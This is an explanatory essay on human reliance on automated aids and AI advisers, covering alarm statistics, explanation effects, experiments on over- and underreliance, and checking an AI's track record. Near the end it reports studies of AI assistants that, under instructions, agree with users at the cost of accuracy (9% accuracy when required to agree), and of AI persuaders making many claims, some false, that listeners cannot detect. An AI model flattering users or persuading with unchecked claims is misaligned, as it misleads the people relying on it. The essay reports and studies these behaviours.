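In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid (one that reports whether something is wrong) must be to do more good than harm. They used 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without an aid. People performed better with more reliable aids. An aid that was about 70% reliable gave no benefit, and with a less reliable one people made more diagnostic errors than they would have without it.

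An automated aid can do harm because people often rely on it even when they could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better without it. One reason is that they have other work to do. Wickens and Dixon found that people with a poor aid protected their performance on the other task and let their diagnosis suffer. In Schuler's experiments, participants accepted detecting threats somewhat less accurately so that they could pay more attention to a tracking task. An aid that makes diagnosis worse may therefore still be useful if the other task matters enough.

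Recent papers still quote the threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), for example, gives it as 70% to 75%. But reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's results, so the figure is an average across very different tasks. The right threshold for a task depends on how well you would do it without the aid.

Lee and See report evidence that trust in an aid falls steeply once its reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. That level seems to depend on the system, how serious its failures are and what people expected.

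People often rely too little on very good aids. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend more on an aid as its reliability rises, but not as much as the improvement warrants. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that showed its answer and how certain that answer was. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the trials and it favoured neither answer. Yet participants used its advice so inefficiently that their performance was close to that of the worst strategies the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements with each other much better than participants combined theirs with the aid's.

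These findings fit together if people adjust their reliance too little when reliability changes, and so follow poor aids too often and good aids too rarely. Poor resolution of trust would produce this pattern. General advice to trust automation more, or less, would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

An alarm's silence is also advice, because it implies that nothing is wrong. The researcher Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished complying with an alarm (acting when it sounds) from relying on it (not acting when it is silent). The same alarm can deserve compliance but not reliance, or the reverse.

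Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults and stays silent on 99% of flights without one. In 100,000 flights, you would expect the following:

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 99 | 999 |
| **Alarm is silent** | 1 | 98,901 |

The alarm is right on 99% of flights, but when it sounds there is only a 9% chance of a fault. Flights without a fault are so much more common that false alarms on just 1% of them far outnumber the real faults. If half of all flights had a fault, 99% of the same alarm's warnings would be true. When the alarm stays silent, it misses a fault only about once in 99,000 flights, mostly because faults are rare.

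Overall reliability is therefore a poor way to judge an alarm for rare events. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right on 99.9% of flights, a higher score than that of the alarm in the table. The 70% threshold can't be applied to such cases either, because experimenters usually make faults much more common than they are in real work so that participants see enough of them.

A pilot who knows that ten out of eleven alarms are false might still be right to respond to every one. Under the threshold rule, responding is worthwhile if catching a real fault does more than about ten times as much good as a needless response does harm. That is easily true when the response is a glance at a gauge, but it may not be when the response is an emergency landing.

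Designers could reduce the false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive. Suppose it then detected 90% of faults and gave a false alarm on only 0.1% of fault-free flights. Nearly half its warnings would be true, but it would miss ten faults in 100,000 flights instead of one. Pilots who responded to every warning would still catch more faults with the original alarm. They would catch fewer with the original if they ignored more than about one in eleven of its warnings at random but heeded every warning from the less sensitive alarm. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers didn't consider how rare the fault was when they chose how sensitive to make the alarm.

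Experiments confirm that people ignore alarms that are usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alarms, most responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. They ignored nearly all of them only when half or fewer were true. Ignoring them is sensible if a needless response and a missed fault are about equally bad, but dangerous if a missed fault is much worse.

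Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they had a way to check them, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload weakened this improvement, leading them to ignore alarms again. A way to check is therefore one of the better remedies for false alarms, provided that people have time to use it.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed faults do more harm. In a flight simulation by Dixon and Wickens (2006), false alarms made people worse at monitoring the aircraft's systems, while missed faults made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep watching the gauges themselves. In a 2007 experiment, false alarms also made people less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. Participants whose aid was right 60% of the time, and whose only errors were false alarms, did worse at a tracking task than people with no aid. But Wickens and Colcombe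 found that student pilots did better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. False alarms probably do less harm when they are easy to dismiss.

Schuler's meta-analysis of such studies found that, overall, people were more likely to comply with an alarm without checking when a larger share of alarms were true, and more likely to rely on silence when silence was more trustworthy. People therefore judge alarms and silence separately, and adjust their reliance on each in the right direction. Missed faults seemed to affect their checking more than false alarms did, but that difference could have been due to chance.

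Telling people about an alarm's record can help if they are given the right figure. In one study that Schuler reviews, participants used an aid that identified targets as friendly or unknown, and those who knew how often its warnings were correct relied on it more appropriately. In another study, researchers told participants what share of faults the automation detected, and performance didn't improve. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but people can't work out how likely a particular alarm is to be true from the detection rate alone. They would also need to know the false alarm rate and how common faults are.

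Even with all three figures, people find the calculation hard. In a 1998 study, 48 doctors tried to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients, like the counts of flights in the table.

### Losing the skill to take over

An aid can also make its users less able to work without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. People monitor a machine badly when it seldom goes wrong, and their manual skills fade when they don't use them. Yet operators are most likely to have to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal ones.

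Later research lists much the same problems. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* mentions reduced attention, a weaker grasp of the situation and a loss of motor skill, which together make operators less able to detect errors and take over. A 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, discusses the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

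Better automation can still reduce accidents even when crews lose skill. Suppose an autopilot fails on ten flights in 100,000 and the crew recover from nine of the failures, which leaves one accident. If a better autopilot fails on only two, accidents would rise only if the crew's recovery rate fell from 90% to below 50%. If it fails on only one, there would be no more accidents than before, even if the crew never recovered. So the loss of skill matters most when automation is reliable enough for people to stop practising but still fails often enough that they have to take over.

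Cars that partly drive themselves may be in this range. Some check whether drivers are paying attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) points out that drivers can defeat this by hanging or wedging an object on the wheel. The paper recommends better monitoring and suggests that training may not be enough. That fits the gauge experiments, in which many people failed to notice the malfunctions that the automation missed, even though they had been told it would miss some.

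Regular periods of manual control are a more promising remedy. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues returned the gauges to participants for ten minutes partway through, which substantially improved their detection of later failures. Short spells of automation may also do little harm to skill. When Parasuraman and colleagues alternated manual and automatic control every ten minutes, they found no lasting loss of performance when participants returned to manual control. But these experiments lasted hours, and Bainbridge was worried about operators who go months or years without practice.

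Practice also helps people judge their own ability. Operators decide whether to take over partly by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. Someone who never works by hand gets no evidence of whether their skill has faded, so they may take over from a machine that would have done better, or hesitate when they should act. A pilot who sometimes flies manually in good weather can check their skill at little risk.

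## Relying on AI advisers: what experiments find and what helps

People who take advice from AI make the same two mistakes as people who work with automated aids: they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Which mistake researchers find depends partly on how they count mistakes.

### Counting the right cases

Most experiments use the judge-adviser method, in which participants answer a question, see an AI's advice, and then answer again. The informative cases are those where a participant's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sorts these cases into four outcomes.

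| Your first answer | The AI's answer | You keep your answer | You switch to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Researchers then calculate two rates: how often you switch when the AI is right and you were wrong, and how often you keep your answer when you were right and the AI is wrong. If you switched at random, the two rates would add up to 100%, however often you switched. A total above 100% means you have some ability to tell good advice from bad, which is called discrimination. A remedy that raises one rate and lowers the other by the same amount has only changed how much you rely on the AI.

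Cases where you and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because you would have given that answer anyway. Suppose again that the adviser is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time and your errors are independent. You would agree on 66 of 100 questions without seeing the advice.

Suppose two people as accurate as you each switch to the AI's answer on 20 of the 34 disagreements. One switches on 18 of the 27 where the AI is right and two of the seven where it is wrong, and gets 86 answers right. The other switches on 13 of the 27 and all of the seven, and gets 76 right. Both end up agreeing with the AI on 86 questions, so their agreement and switching rates are identical despite their different scores.

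Researchers still often use these weaker measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched answers. Ten used an older scheme that counts you as overreliant whenever you and the AI both end up wrong, even if you were already wrong before seeing the advice.

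A trust questionnaire measures behaviour even less directly. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Even an honest rating is a single number, and the two people in the example could give the same one. Ratings predict behaviour to some extent, but they don't show whether someone follows the right answers.

Asking people for a first answer, however, seems to make them less willing to defer to the AI. Since 20 of the 22 experiments used this method, the results may understate how often people accept wrong answers in everyday life, where they can ask a chatbot before thinking about the question.

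### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Before answering, participants could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

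In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people could have used the chatbot but didn't.

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73.2%. It is lower partly because it includes people in the last experiment who earned money for right answers and got feedback on how they were doing. In the other 26.8% of cases across the three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer, and most of them then solved the puzzle.

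The 14-point loss is a better guide to the harm than either figure. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without any help, and Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, so neither figure shows how many people the chatbot misled. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. In that case, roughly a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced right ones.

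Participants also had good reason to expect right answers, since an ordinary chatbot can solve most puzzles like these. Even the sabotaged chatbot, which was right about half the time, helped on average. People with it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. By these figures, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised the average score.

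Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", though they agree that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. More worryingly, participants didn't seem to notice the errors. Those with the chatbot reported 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall reliably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while people who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

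### Ignoring right answers

Experts with an established way of working can make the opposite mistake. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of an infection. Some then saw the result of a urine dipstick test and others saw an AI prediction, and they all estimated again. The researchers made the test and the AI equally accurate and told the physicians how accurate they were.

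The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when a result came from the AI than when the same result came from a dipstick. About a third of them largely ignored the AI.

This gap could have arisen because physicians overreact to dipsticks, so Huang and colleagues also compared their estimates with Bayes' rule. A common dipstick test is positive in 81% of patients with an infection and negative in 58% of those without one. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by only 1.9, while a negative result divides them by about three. Physicians allowed for this difference when they used a dipstick, but those who used the AI responded about correctly to its positive predictions and too little to its negative ones. Physicians were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

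The physicians who ignored the AI prescribed much like the others, but their clinics used less technology. They tended to be sceptical of the tool and to worry that they couldn't see how it worked. Some of this caution may have been reasonable. The AI was hypothetical, and doctors might doubt, as they wouldn't with a dipstick test, that a new tool would be as accurate in their own clinics as its makers promised.

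Experienced quiz players also lost more right answers by missing good AI advice than by accepting bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 players in teams gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then made a final decision. The teams' rates of missed help (3.9%) and of being misled (1.7%) are percentages of different sets of questions, but the accuracy figures allow a rough conversion. On about 38 of every 100 questions, the team was wrong at first and at least one AI was right. On about 43, the team was right at first. Teams therefore lost about 1.5 right answers per 100 questions by missing help, and less than one by being misled.

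Both losses are much smaller than the gain in the teams' accuracy, which rose from 43% to 82%. The players made few errors of either kind, so the result doesn't show that experts badly underuse AI. These players knew the game well, discussed each answer and could compare two AIs.

People can also give an AI too little weight and still become too confident. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to read, sometimes with an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its help didn't make them more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

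Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%. An AI's estimate is also 70%. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the chance rises to 84%. If the AI has only detected the same shadow, the chance should stay at 70%. The Danish physicians made the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Even when the researchers told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, they adjusted for it almost as much as if it were new evidence.

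### What pushes people towards one mistake

How much people rely on AI depends a good deal on what they know about the question. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely on AI more heavily as tasks become harder. This is sensible if the AI's accuracy falls less than theirs, but harmful if the AI also gets the hard questions wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes a study of skin diagnosis in which the people who did worst without help deferred to the AI most. They had the most to gain from good advice, but were also the least able to tell when it was bad.

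People take more care over AI advice when a mistake would embarrass them, as in an email to their boss, than when little is at stake, as in judging whether a stranger's tweet sounds positive. Time pressure made little difference in Shaw and Nave's experiment. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, compared with 75% for people with no limit.

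The form of the advice may explain part of the difference between the puzzle solvers and the Danish physicians. A chatbot gives a finished answer, which takes no effort to accept. The physicians received one more piece of evidence and had to work out how far it should change an estimate they had already made. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the participants' expertise and familiarity with the tool. Watching an algorithm make mistakes can also make people less willing to use it, even when it outperforms a human.

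Support from another source can make people cling to a mistake. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as a quiz team and the other AI was right, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. That figure counts only cases in which the match was misleading, so calling the teams stubborn is partly hindsight. Matching answers to an open-ended question are usually a good sign, and it was reasonable for the teams to rely on them, although it would have been better to ask whether the other AI's answer reflected something they had missed.

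The pattern of an AI's errors can also make it harder to judge when to rely on it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people decided whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two versions of a diagnostic tool. One version was trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at deciding when to rely on that version, but they improved over time with the version trained on balanced data.

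### Stated confidence

Showing people how confident the AI is should help them decide when to rely on it. If its confidence is higher when it is right, they can follow the confident answers and check the others. The radiologists' results suggest that the AI's confidence could have guided them in this way. AI help improved their readings when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would not have lost accuracy this way, because they could have ignored an uninformative prediction.

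Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide who should read an X-ray. They calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment properly, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This improves the results without requiring anyone to get better at telling when the AI is right, but it means letting the AI make some diagnoses by itself, which raises legal as well as statistical questions.

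Confidence figures can also be almost useless for choosing between AI systems. The quiz teams' AI teammates came from different developers, and one system's 90% could mean something quite different from another's. When the AIs disagreed and teams went with the more confident one, they were right only a little over half the time.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested stated probabilities and explanations in one experiment. The 257 participants were medical students, though the paper often calls them physicians. For each of 15 patients, they divided 100 probability points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, while others saw its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also saw an explanation.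 The table gives the average probability students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| What the students saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two choices with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

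Seeing probabilities mostly made students rely on the AI less. With or without an explanation, students who saw them did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, and their overall scores were no higher. They may have done better when the AI was wrong partly because the second choice could have been the right drug.

When the AI was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse with an explanation if they also saw probabilities, but only 3.1 points worse if they didn't. Khanna and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from this, arguing that probabilities make the problem worse. But probabilities still gave some protection in those cases, even though explanations took much of it away. Students who saw both did better than students who saw an explained recommendation without probabilities (11.6% against 7.3%).

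### Explanations

Explanations give people something to check, and in several experiments they raise average accuracy. But they often do this by making people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right.

The clearest figures come from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each photograph showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

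| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gains and losses grow together, as they would if people relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations gave the best overall results only because the AI was right 83% of the time. By these figures, they would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

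Few of the written explanations contained invented symptoms. When the AI misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, for example, the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a recognised warning sign. A layperson could see the mismatch in the photograph but couldn't check that some harmless moles have it too. According to Zewe, people even found vague explanations more convincing.

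The medical students show the same pattern. Explanations raised the probability students gave to the right drug by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The students most at risk were those who had chosen the right drug before seeing wrong advice. They ended up giving it a probability of 36% when the advice had no explanation and 21% when it had one. Explanations also changed students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so they seem to have made students slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

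Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model's explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. In terms of Bayes' rule, a persuasive explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence of whether the answer is right. People treat it as evidence anyway, perhaps because people who don't know what they are talking about often hesitate or contradict themselves.

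Explanations could help people tell good advice from bad if bad answers came with visibly bad reasons. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) supports this. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both correct or both wrong, and did harm when only one of the two was correct.

Specific reasons also seem more useful than general ones. Quiz teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question. But quotations and wording that resembled the question also swayed the players. The AI's understanding of the question and the coherence of its reasoning were better signs of a right answer, though they take more effort to judge.

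Some experts benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it only gave them, and the dermatologists' level of experience made no clear difference. This is evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't prove that they help people tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average accuracy.

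Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph. They did best with the AI's prediction alone, and wrong advice didn't lower their accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors can resist an AI's errors. But part of the reason may be that the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, which left little room for their accuracy to fall.

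Although they did better with AI help, their first choice was still right only about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They would have done more than twice as well by always putting its answer first. They often seem to have listed it second or third instead, since the right disease was among their top three about 60% of the time. By the four-outcome measure, many of these cases would count as underreliance.

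Experience probably does give some protection, though. Laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, 320 medical students also did the physicians' task, and they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

### Answering before you see the advice

In the dermatology study, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI reports that written explanations led physicians to defer to the AI especially strongly when they read them first. An explanation can help doctors test a diagnosis they have already made, but they may base their diagnosis on it if they read it beforehand.

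This doesn't prove that answering first improves discrimination. Experiments with human advisers show that people tend to favour an answer they have committed to, so they may resist right advice as well as wrong. That would be a bad trade-off for the physicians in this study, who already gave too little weight to an AI far more accurate than they were, but a better one for someone about as accurate as the AI.

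The review by Raees and Papangelis is more encouraging. The few remedies it lists as improving appropriate reliance include asking for a second opinion and using designs that make people stop and think, for instance by asking for their own answer first or delaying the advice. Most explanations based on examples or highlighted features had no clear effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. But each entry in the list is based on at most three studies. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople or online workers, often doing tasks they had no particular reason to care about.

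However well people weigh the advice, answering first also lets them use disagreements with the AI to decide which answers to check.

### Feedback and payment

In their last experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and gave them an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with both payment and feedback rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those with neither. They also followed its right answers more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of everything it said.

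Of the remedies covered here, payment combined with feedback has the best evidence for helping people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Without either, people followed right answers only about eight percentage points more often than wrong ones. With both, the gap was about 35 points, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. People who received both also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot (64% right, against 42%), so thinking harder probably accounts for much of the improvement. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need to judge whether the chatbot is trustworthy. Extra thought will help less on questions that people can't answer however hard they try, such as whether an unusual mole is dangerous.

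Feedback over a longer period seems to teach people which AI to believe. The quiz teams knew nothing about their AI teammates at first but could watch them play. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones. The topics changed from round to round, so practice may not explain all the improvement.

Players were slower to act on what they learned when an AI teammate could buzz in without asking them, as it could on some questions. A wrong answer could cost the team points, but teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, but 73% of the mutes came too late. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average in a game of 20. Those teams had given up on an AI after a few early mistakes and lost the right answers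 it would have given later.

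## Deciding whether an AI adviser's record applies to your question

A good record is a reason to trust the next answer only if the next question resembles the earlier ones and the adviser hasn't changed. You can usually assume both with a family doctor, but often not with an AI adviser, because its ability may vary sharply between tasks that look alike and its developer may replace the model within months. This makes it harder than it sounds to check Lange's first condition for deferring to an AI system, that the question lies in a domain where the system has proved reliable.

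### Uneven ability

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, finish research work without help. Its estimates are 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's figures for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

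Someone who had only seen these agents monitor training runs would expect far too much of their code. Inferring one skill from another is fairly safe with people, since anyone who can do advanced mathematics can usually count. *The Shape of AI* uses the term "jagged frontier", which its author helped coin in 2023, to describe how AI does some work extremely well and other work badly, with little relation to how hard people find it. One of its examples is AI that could do very hard mathematics but struggled with fairly simple visual puzzles.

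An adviser with a low success rate can still be useful. Suppose a task would take you three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, you do the task yourself. If you miss a failure, you lose ten hours more than if you had done the task yourself. The table shows the average time you save per task.

| Agent's success rate | You catch every failure | You miss one failure in five |
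|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 25% | 15 minutes | −1.2 hours |

If you catch every failure, the agent is worth trying whenever it succeeds more than one time in six, but if you miss some, you lose time by using the 25% agent. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so the second column is probably more realistic.

Published tests may also be a poor guide to messy work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less clear-cut test, in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing credit to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the two submissions and rejected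 both. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But a record on well-defined tasks wouldn't have been enough to predict the result.

### When the model changes

In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. If you had given the March agents three typical tasks of this length, they would have had a 46% chance of failing all three, and you might reasonably have given up on them. In October, three new attempts would have had an 84% chance of at least one success. Someone who still relied on their impression from March would underestimate the October agents.

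A good record can also stop applying when the model changes, because a new model can be better on average but worse on your kind of question. Suppose the old model got 90 of your 100 questions right and the new one gets five of its first eight. If you pool the two records, the formula for short records gives 87%. If you ignore the old model, the formula gives 60%. A sensible compromise is to count the old record as only ten answers, nine of them right, which gives 75%. How heavily to count the old record depends on how similar successive models have been.

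An AI model's record may not apply to the assistant you're using if the two have different tools or instructions. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without, while GLM 5.3 solved 21 with it and 26 without. Each agent made only one attempt under each condition, so differences of this size may be chance. Instructions can matter much more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different hidden instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The model's accuracy was 82% when it was told to put accuracy first, 60% when it was given no particular manner, and 9% when it was required to agree.

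The practical approach is to keep a private set of questions like the ones you ask, with verified answers, and rerun it whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change. The set can be short if you only want to detect a large decline, since Wald's sequential test can distinguish 90% accuracy from 60% in about seven cases on average. The questions should stay private because a developer may train the next model on published ones, and that model could then pass from memory.

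### Shared errors and pooled records

Suppose doctors each misjudge 2% of cases, independently of one another. The chance that two of them both misjudge yours is 0.04%. If both always follow the same AI system, which also misjudges 2% of cases, that chance rises to 2%. Each doctor is as accurate as before, but a second opinion no longer catches any errors.

Asking more copies of the same model hardly helps. If the errors of *N* advisers have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, the advisers are worth

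*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. The experiment used older models, such as Llama and GLM4.

Models from different companies may not be independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. But these figures overstate how far the models share mistakes, because each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so an unpredictable outcome shifts every model's error in the same direction. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated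 errors, though neither has made a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a cleaner measure, which is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with five options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a quarter of the time. If yours match much more often than that, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

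People who use the same AI adviser can pool what they learn about it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers. Someone who checks ten answers has a 99% chance of seeing no such mistake. If 10,000 people each report ten checked answers, the pooled record will contain about 100 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate and perhaps to see which questions cause them. The developer can then correct the fault for everyone at once, which nobody can do for 10,000 separate doctors. The record has to include successes as well as complaints, and separate easy questions from hard ones.

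### Persuasion and flattery

People without a record to go on may judge an answer by how convincing it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how risky this can be. In the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could earn large bonuses. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

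The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader made more false claims, since the share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

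The researchers had told these systems to persuade, but most people's AI advisers have no such instruction. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But for someone deciding today whether to believe an answer, feeling convinced is poor evidence that it is right. It is usually better to ask for the two or three claims the conclusion depends on and look those up.

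Flattery can also lead users to rate a more accurate adviser lower. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of their assistants. Participants found the assistant that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the one with no special instructions. The evidence that it was more accurate comes from separate tests, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions. The study shows that satisfaction ratings are a bad substitute for a track record, although it doesn't show that the less popular assistant gave these users better help.

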